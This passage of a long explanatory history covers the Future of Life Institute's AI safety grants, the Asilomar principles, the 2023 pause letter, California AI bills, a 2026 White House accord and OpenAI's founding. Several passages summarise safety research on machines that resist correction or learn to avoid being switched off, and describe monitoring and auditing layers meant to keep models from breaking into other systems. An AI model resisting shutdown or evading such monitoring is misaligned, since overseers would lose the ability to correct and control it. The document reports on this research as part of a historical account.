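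Reviewers also favoured cheap projects. On their advice, FLI told finalists by email that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. FLI's grants left more money for research than most, because FLI let universities take at most 15% for overheads, their general running costs. Even so, several applicants told GiveWell they were thinking of withdrawing.

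Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell never learned why, but suspected that pressure on budgets had contributed. It thought this might also help explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In hindsight that was a serious gap, since the most capable AI systems of the following decade were deep neural networks.

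### Where the money came from

Musk's money came with a condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it very hard to spend the whole $6 million. If the panel had committed the first year's $2 million and a quarter of it had gone to one-year projects, only $1.5 million of commitments would have carried over into each of the next two years. A total of $1 million would have gone unspent while good proposals went unfunded.

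To deal with this, Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, helped to rework about ten budgets, in some cases spreading a one- or two-year project over three years. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $1,186,000, which could pay for shorter projects. It had told FLI around May to expect at least $1 million, and settled the exact amount at the June meeting so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest.

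GiveWell gave several reasons for the grant. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and seemed unlikely to give more, so good proposals would have gone unfunded without GiveWell's money. Talented applicants might have lost interest in AI safety for good if FLI had rejected them. GiveWell also valued the success of the field's first competition as a whole, separately from the results of the extra projects.

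FLI has published several totals for the round, and they do not agree:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $6 million | Musk's money, as planned in January 2015 |
| $7,186,000 | That sum plus Open Philanthropy's grant |
| About $7 million, or $7.1 million | The total that FLI gave in 2015 |
| $6,704,830 | The 37 recommended grants, added up one by one |
| $6.5 million | The total now on FLI's page about the programme |

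The 2015 total is evidently the sum of the two contributions. The individual grants add up to almost half a million dollars less. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to these grants, Musk's share was about $5.5 million. The yearly limit would tend to produce a shortfall like this. The $6.5 million figure may be what FLI eventually paid out, because it made the later payments only to projects that were going well, but this is a guess.

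The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Four grants for conferences and education came to about $450,000. The other 32 grants went to research projects and averaged just under $150,000, with 11 at $100,000 or less.

### What the researchers did with it

Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how to give machines the values of the people they serve. His proposal already described the core of the project as a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, so the grant helped him and his students develop the idea but did not prompt it. The Future of Life Institute lists the 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* among the programme's results. That paper introduced the assistance game, the basis of Russell's later work on provably beneficial AI. In spring 2016 he and two colleagues also taught a graduate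 course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI".

Owain Evans at Oxford took up the problem that Russell illustrated with the losing chess player. With $227,212, he set out to write programs that could infer what people want while allowing for temptation, procrastination and false beliefs. Such a program could infer, for example, that a smoker who lights up every morning wants to stop. FLI's list includes a 2015 paper on this problem, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. These two grants most clearly led to papers that did what the applicants proposed.

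Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, asked for much less and received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted. An assistant that answers a thousand emails a day cannot ask its owner about each one, but it could predict her answer and check with her now and then. It could go wrong by predicting badly or by handling matters too complicated for her to judge. FLI lists no paper by Christiano. He later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also relies on predicting people's judgements, but this similarity is weak evidence that the grant contributed to that work.

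The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, received $250,000 for mathematical work on the goals of superintelligent systems. Benja Fallenstein, who led the project, compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. Tsiolkovsky derived the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. MIRI planned to develop simple models of machines that do not resist correction, along with theories of how a machine should reason about itself and cooperate with others.

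In one of the MIRI papers on FLI's list, Jessica Taylor proposes a "quantilizer" as a safer alternative to a machine that always picks the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might plausibly take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top portion, say the best 10%. This makes each of those actions at most ten times as likely. If people would do something disastrous once in a million tries, the machine does it at most once in 100,000. A machine that maximises its score has no such limit, because the disastrous action may be the one that scores highest, as when the vacuum cleaner dumps out its dirt to collect it again. But a quantilizer is only as safe as the people whose actions it starts from, and it gives up some performance.

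MIRI also held a 22-day series of talks and workshops with the Future of Humanity Institute in June 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. Ryan Carey, who published his objection to Russell's framework the following year, took part in two of the workshops.

Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a small project to forecast the development of AI. It was estimating how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain, and collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress to see how common they are. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, and that the project no longer urgently needed support. This is unusually direct evidence that a grant made a difference, since a project that urgently needed money might well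 have shrunk or stopped without it.

Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which received $255,160, worked on systems that recognise when they are likely to be wrong. In a 2016 paper, the group described a program that considers every rule consistent with its training examples. It answers only if all the rules give the same answer, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. Its answers are always right if the correct rule is among those it considers, which is the same condition that Russell attached to the starting beliefs of his robots. Jacob Steinhardt, a student at Stanford, helped to organise a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference that year, with support from the programme. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop helped to build the field.

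Bostrom's Oxford-Cambridge Strategic AI Research Centre was to work out policies for governments and companies before superintelligence arrived. By 2016 it had held workshops on controlling AI and on developing it responsibly, and participants in the second looked for flaws in the centre's plans. Bostrom published a report on whether AI developers should share their work openly, an important question for the newly founded OpenAI.

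Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, wrote a paper with Laurent Orseau on machines that people can safely interrupt. For example, a robot might get more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people switch it off and carry it in whenever it rains. It may learn to stay indoors, because the interruptions reduce its reward for working outside. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods avoid this bias and that others need only a small change. Their result doesn't cover a machine that can predict being switched off and plan to avoid it.

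### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, when the projects had been running for about a year and a half. It cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended.

Both figures are generous. FLI's published list of papers has exactly 43 entries, so it is probably the source of the count, but eight of them name no journal, conference or workshop. One is a technical report from 2013, two years before the competition. The accompanying list of workshop appearances includes lectures and panels that were not research workshops, though they may have done a lot for the subject's reputation. Russell alone has 19 entries, among them a TEDx talk and two sessions at Davos.

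Daniel Dewey, who made several of the judgements in the review, thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. He was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients somewhat likely to have done similar work without the grants.

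About eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is encouraging, since the panel had ranked these projects lowest among the winners. Open Philanthropy contributed just under $200,000 for each project that went well. But FLI might have funded some of the eight without that money by cutting other people's budgets.

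The review also found that many of the three-year projects had budgets of only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. This surprised Open Philanthropy, which planned to find out more. A professor with such a grant cannot hire a student for the new topic unless another grant covers the rest of the cost. It is then hard to tell which grant produced the results. FLI also had to issue the three-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for grantees to plan their hiring.

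Open Philanthropy said that it had become more concerned about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. It named no examples, and an outsider can't easily find them. FLI's list includes a paper by Russell and a colleague on tree search, a general method for planning ahead that also helps programs to play games. The paper might have been necessary for one of Russell's stated aims, studying how machines with limited computing power should act, or his group might have written it anyway. Researchers can also continue earlier work without relabelling it. Andre Platzer of Carnegie Mellon openly proposed to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that vehicles and aircraft behave safely, to handle systems that use AI.

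The reviewers were well informed but not independent. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. GiveWell had also disclosed friendships and working relationships between its staff and many applicants. But the reviewers admitted they had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in their ratings. They also reported unflattering conclusions about their own grant. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth his time.

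### The remaining $4 million

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the winners in 2015, it said it would spend the other $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The second round didn't open until 2018. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, FLI promised to award "millions more", wrote that AI safety had grown since the first round began, and narrowed the subject to the safety of AGI.

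This time, 181 teams asked for $47 million, and the Future of Life Institute gave ten of them a total of $2 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with about one in eight in 2015. The average grant was larger, at $200,000.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the projects. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on AI governance. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the same amount to study the control of an idealised, fully general AI. Evans won a second grant, to find out whether people could get trustworthy answers to hard questions by breaking them into small pieces. The Anh Han of Teesside University set out to model when competitors in an AI race would keep a promise to work safely, and how others could encourage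 them to keep it.

Conn describes both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million. The first used $5.5 million to $6 million and the second used $2 million, which leaves at least $2 million unaccounted for. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) mentions a $4 million payment from the Musk Foundation to FLI. This was probably a new gift rather than the balance of the old one, since it came years later and was larger than the unaccounted-for amount.

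### What would have happened without the grants

Musk's pledge clearly caused the competition to take place when it did. His was the only money behind it at the start, and Open Philanthropy joined later. But Open Philanthropy had chosen risks from AI as a priority in March 2015, only two months after Musk's announcement and before it decided to contribute to the competition. It would probably have funded some of the same people within a few years, so Musk's money partly served to make the research happen sooner.

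An earlier start can be valuable in itself. For example, students who took up the subject in 2015 could supervise others by 2020. The competition also gave Open Philanthropy experience in a field where it had little, and Dewey became its programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy thought the process might also have deepened Amodei's interest in safety, but was less confident about that.

The 2017 review shows only roughly which projects depended on the competition. Nine probably did, and the eight from the effective altruism movement may well have happened anyway. The review reaches no clear conclusion about the other 20, though they include the four that Dewey rated most useful to the field. It would be wrong to credit Musk with all 37 projects or all 43 papers.

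A fairer test would compare the weakest winners with the strongest rejected applicants. The two groups should have been about equally good when they applied, so if the winners went on to do much more safety research, the grants would be the likely reason. FLI turned down more than 250 applicants, enough for this comparison. But GiveWell could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders do not know which of those applicants were strongest.

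Evidence from government funders gives limited support to the hope that famous academics would make the subject respectable. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals, and it now thought academics like him might have somewhat more influence on such calls than it had expected. If a private gift leads a public agency to pay for research, the donor's effect can be many times the size of the gift. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link with an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence of one.

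Musk's money may have had little effect even in the NSF case. An NSF official had approached Russell partly because of the January open letter, which came out before Musk's pledge. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any role.

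## Agree on rules, and slow down when needed

Safety research helps only if developers use it, and using it takes time. Suppose one of the 2015 grantees had found a reliable test for whether a machine would resist being switched off, but the test took a year to run. A company that ran it would reach the market a year after a competitor that skipped it. A second view of how to make AI beneficial is that norms, laws or a joint pause must bind all the leading developers at once, because a company that was careful alone would fall too far behind. Musk was already inclined toward this view in his 2014 talk at MIT, and he has kept calling for regulation while building AI himself.

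### Why no company slows down alone

Imagine two companies racing to build AGI for a prize worth 100, which only the winner gets. If both work at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one hurries and the other takes care, the one that hurries wins 90% of the time. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing, and a hurried winner has a 20% chance. Each company's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that it then avoids disaster, times 100:

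| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Hurry | 72 | 40 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and expect 40 each. If both had taken care, each would have expected 47.5, and the risk of disaster would have been a quarter as large. Their managers can understand this and still have no reason to slow down first.

A penalty for hurrying can change their choice. If every company that hurries is caught, a penalty above 30.5 makes taking care the better option whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to be above 61. A rule therefore needs ways to detect and punish violations, and a promise with neither leaves the payoffs unchanged.

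The example assumes that each company cares only about winning. If both valued a rival's safe success as highly as their own, being careful would always be the better choice. But Musk says he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and people who found AI companies for reasons like that probably care who wins.

### The Asilomar principles

From 5 to 8 January 2017, FLI brought more than 100 researchers and other guests to Asilomar for a conference called Beneficial AI 2017, the first attempt to agree on norms for the whole field. CSER (2017) described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk appeared on a panel about superintelligence. Molecular biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, after halting some of their own experiments until they could agree on rules.

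FLI wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. According to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), its staff began by reading reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensing the recommendations into a draft list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked everyone about every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

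A threshold that high favours statements that are hard to object to, such as the preference for beneficial over undirected intelligence that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This sums up the second view, but it doesn't specify which standards apply, who checks them or what happens to a team that cuts corners. The two companies in the example above could sign it and would still hurry.

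FLI now counts 5,720 signatures. Musk, Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei all signed. By the end of 2023 they held senior positions at competing developers: xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

As with the 2015 open letter, people signed without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted a principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but it bothered him that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Bill Hibbard objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017) that only two principles concerned transparency, one about explaining harm after it happened and the other about explaining court decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of their most advanced systems. Without at least that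 disclosure, no one could check whether developers were cutting corners.

FLI calls the principles one of the most influential sets of their kind. Lawmakers have borrowed from them most clearly in resolutions, which express an opinion but impose no duties. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, and a resolution introduced there in 2023, available on LegiScan, recites all 23. Binding laws such as the European Union's AI Act cover some of the same subjects, but that doesn't show that their drafters drew on the principles.

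### Weapons, and regulation before the damage

Musk's first joint appeals for binding rules were about weapons. In July 2015 he signed an FLI letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017 he and 115 other founders of AI and robotics companies asked the United Nations to protect people from such weapons. Signatories of the 2018 letter went further and pledged not to help develop, make or trade such weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who campaigned for a ban, worried less about superintelligence than about armies fielding "stupid AI" that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians.

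Musk gave up little by signing these, since he wasn't selling autonomous weapons. The signatures have not yet led to a treaty, and in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating one.

In July 2017, Musk argued more broadly to the US National Governors Association that governments should regulate AI in advance, because waiting until it had hurt people, as they normally do with products, would be too late. He suggested that they first set up an agency to learn what developers were doing, then have it write rules once it understood the subject. This is a sensible order, though the agency could learn little unless companies had to share information with it.

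### The six-month pause

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model the public had seen. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Companies could keep selling existing products and doing other AI research.

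Musk's was the most famous name on the letter, but FLI's staff wrote it after consulting Stuart Russell, the Montreal AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the total is now 31,810. The Decoder noticed three DeepMind researchers among the early signatories. Pranksters also added the names of some people who had never signed, because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to check names.

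The signatories did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a model's power. It also admitted that the new laws and institutions it wanted would take much longer than six months. It mainly hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate. FLI believed these companies would like to stop but felt pressure from competitors, as the companies in the example do.

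No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was describing OpenAI's own schedule and made no commitment. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that companies then sped up development and invested vast sums in infrastructure.

Musk helped accelerate AI development. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the pause letter, and he announced the company in July. It released its first Grok chatbot in November. In xAI's own tests, the model behind Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would have allowed all of this.

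### Did the signatories want to catch up?

That gap in the terms supports the most common criticism of Musk for signing, that companies call for a pause when they are losing. If the leader is a year ahead and stops at the limit for six months while a follower still below the limit keeps training, the lead shrinks to six months. Kahn's list of early signatories included others in the same position as Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who also ran AI companies.

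FLI answered a version of the charge about foreign competitors by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they can't control. The first claim is true of anyone more than six months behind, but a competitor could still gain a lot by halving a rival's lead. FLI could have asked every company to freeze its largest training runs at their current size, which would have preserved the gaps between companies but also stopped small ones whose models posed little danger.

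The charge doesn't apply to Russell or Bengio, who had no lagging company, and a policy can be right even if some of its supporters would profit from it. But the charge does weaken the signature as evidence about Musk, because he asked his competitors for a sacrifice he would not have had to make.

### Present harms

Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell that described language models as stitching together plausible text without reference to meaning. The four published a reply to the letter on 31 March 2023.

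They wrote that AI companies were already doing harm by exploiting workers, taking people's data without asking, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, warnings about "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from these harms and advertised the products as more capable than they were. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but wanted regulation to begin with transparency, requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs.

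FLI replied that people can worry about both kinds of harm and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, which answers the accusation of indifference. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about AGI but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. Still, the letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs only in passing, and lawmakers have limited time, so the critics could reasonably fear that their concerns would come second.

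The two camps disagreed more about what AI might become than about policy. Even people who rejected the critics' reasons for proposing disclosure should have wanted it if they feared extinction, because nobody can verify a pause without knowing what companies are training.

### From SB 1047 to "Dario is right"

In August 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would almost certainly have applied to his own company, xAI, which was then building Colossus, a very large computing centre in Memphis. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed. OpenAI opposed the bill. Musk wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, since he had advocated regulating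 AI for more than 20 years.

Of Musk's public stands on regulation, his support for California's SB 1047 is the best evidence that he was sincere. He accepted an enforceable duty that would have cost xAI money, though it would have cost his competitors money too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost.

Musk apparently did not go as far a year later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Musk was not among the prominent signatories FLI announced, and there is no public sign that he has joined since. His signature could have gone unnoticed among the more than 134,000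 that FLI now counts, but FLI would have had good reason to publicise it. The ban would have applied to xAI, which was trying to build superintelligence.

By the summer of 2026, heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown themselves. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) lists an appeal from Anthropic in June, one from Altman in July and a petition by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that he had become convinced that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). He blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom.

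Amodei proposed three steps, summarised in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate, and eventually a global agreement would include China. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research and public debate. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

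Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (ABC Color, 2026) noted that he did not expressly offer evaluators access to his own company. Grech complained that Musk gave up nothing by writing those three words, and that neither Musk nor Altman defended the idea after Donald Trump attacked it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 14 September Trump had dismissed a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins with AI wins.

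Grech was a little unfair about the silence. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported on 15 September that Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models before release, expanding his July proposal. Rivals have the expertise to find dangerous behaviour that outsiders might miss, but they also profit from delaying a competitor's product, so a neutral party would have to settle disputes. Testing would slow developers down only if a bad result could stop a release.

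There was again reason to suspect that Musk wanted time to catch up. In August he had told newly acquired staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to an account in Pearl (2026), *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. The same month, he also argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

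Yet he also had a financial reason to want his rivals to keep training. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, rents computing power to Anthropic for a reported $3.1 billion a month, according to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. A slowdown in training could reduce that income. Amodei, who was asking for the slowdown, led Anthropic, the company Musk was trying to catch.

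### xAI and the disclosure law

While Musk was endorsing rules in general, xAI was fighting Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed it in the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, developers must state where their datasets came from, who owns them, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. They don't have to reveal the data itself or a model's design, so the law requires less than *Stochastic Parrots* had called for.

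xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. In a January motion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it told the court that enforcement would "gut the AI industry". OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing.

In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown what was special about its own datasets. He did not rule that the law was constitutional, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

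xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. On the other side, Columbia University's Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in support of transparency. A federal appeals panel heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. It had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

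Musk can oppose AB 2013 and support safety regulation without contradicting himself. A list of data sources doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and competitors may use it to find good data. xAI made the same distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI but objected to the code's copyright provisions. Still, AB 2013 is a mild transparency law that xAI's main competitors accepted. If xAI wins on free-speech grounds, states may also find it harder to make developers publish facts about safety.

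### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after "Dario is right", Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other company signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

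The one-page accord sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer gave xAI a commitment that Musk's September post had lacked. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose ones that suit it. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. In the two-company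 race, the payoffs would be the same as before, unless bad publicity lowered a company's payoff by more than 30.5. The signatories did agree to keep meeting to develop standards, which might one day become law.

An enforceable slowdown would require inspectors, and critics fear how much they would have to inspect. At a *New York Times* conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink with Musk, replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

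For now he is probably exaggerating. The largest training runs need enormous data centres. Musk says his company has installed more than a million specialised processors, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Inspectors could find an installation of that size without reading anybody's email. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips, so under a permanent ban inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers. The year or two that Amodei asked for would need much less surveillance.

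## Build the technology in an open nonprofit: OpenAI from 2015 to 2018

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the field's 50 or so best researchers and hold its technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that evening, "Probably worth a conversation." The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit and emails that OpenAI published.

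A third view of how to make AI beneficial was that a nonprofit laboratory should keep up with Google and share its work. On this view, AGI was coming whatever anyone did, and Google was ahead. A company answers to its shareholders, so if Google got there first, one firm's interests would decide what AGI was for. The laboratory would prevent this by giving everyone else the technology too. In its launch statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote of the need for a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Such a laboratory would have more influence over AGI than a grant-maker and, unlike a pause, would not require competitors to agree.

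### The founding

Musk's own explanation starts with the quarrel in which, he says, Larry Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. The story rests on Musk's word, and the published emails don't mention it, although OpenAI or the court blacked out some passages.

Musk's alarm about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is much better documented. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for that description. Three days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, adding that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, later told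 him that they too worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory to build AGI, starting with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five men from the technology industry would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

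In November, Musk told Altman that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus YC shares would muddle their incentives, and that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. The founders went ahead with a nonprofit anyway.

Their most important recruit was Sutskever, who was leaving Google. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. Altman soon reported that Sutskever had given his word, and OpenAI announced itself that afternoon. Altman's message is the only evidence of a mass counteroffer, and he didn't name his source. But in an email two months later, Brockman mentioned the large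 sums Google had offered Sutskever, so Google seems to have made at least one such offer.

### The billion dollars

OpenAI launched with $1 billion in commitments. In November 2015 Musk had proposed announcing that figure, telling Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

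The launch statement listed nine donors but not the amount each had pledged. Six were individuals: Musk, Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the YC co-founder Jessica Livingston and the investor Peter Thiel. The others were Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, YC's research nonprofit. OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

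OpenAI received far less in donations than the $1 billion announced. It later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The total was roughly $135 million, about 14% of the announced sum, and Musk's share was less than a third.

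Musk has said he gave more. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding". A and B rounds are stages of investment in a start-up, and Altman told a colleague that he didn't know what Musk meant by them. In 2023 Musk put his donations at about $100 million. The figure cited at the 2026 trial was $38 million, which fits OpenAI's account and would make his share a little under 30%. OpenAI's totals aren't broken down by year, so he may still have supplied most of the money at the beginning. He evidently paid in instalments, because in September 2017 he threatened to stop.

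Musk's promise to cover any funding gap would have cost him more than $800 million if anyone had held him to the full $1 billion. But he made it in an email to a colleague about how to word an announcement, and the announcement itself gave the nonprofit no money for computers.

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing time with a list price of $60 million for $10 million. The $50 million discount was more than Musk gave OpenAI in total. In return, Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud service. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and he approved a deal only after Microsoft dropped that condition.

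### The case for openness

Altman and Musk explained why they wanted to share their work in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). With a point about recruitment that the founders made among themselves, their argument runs:

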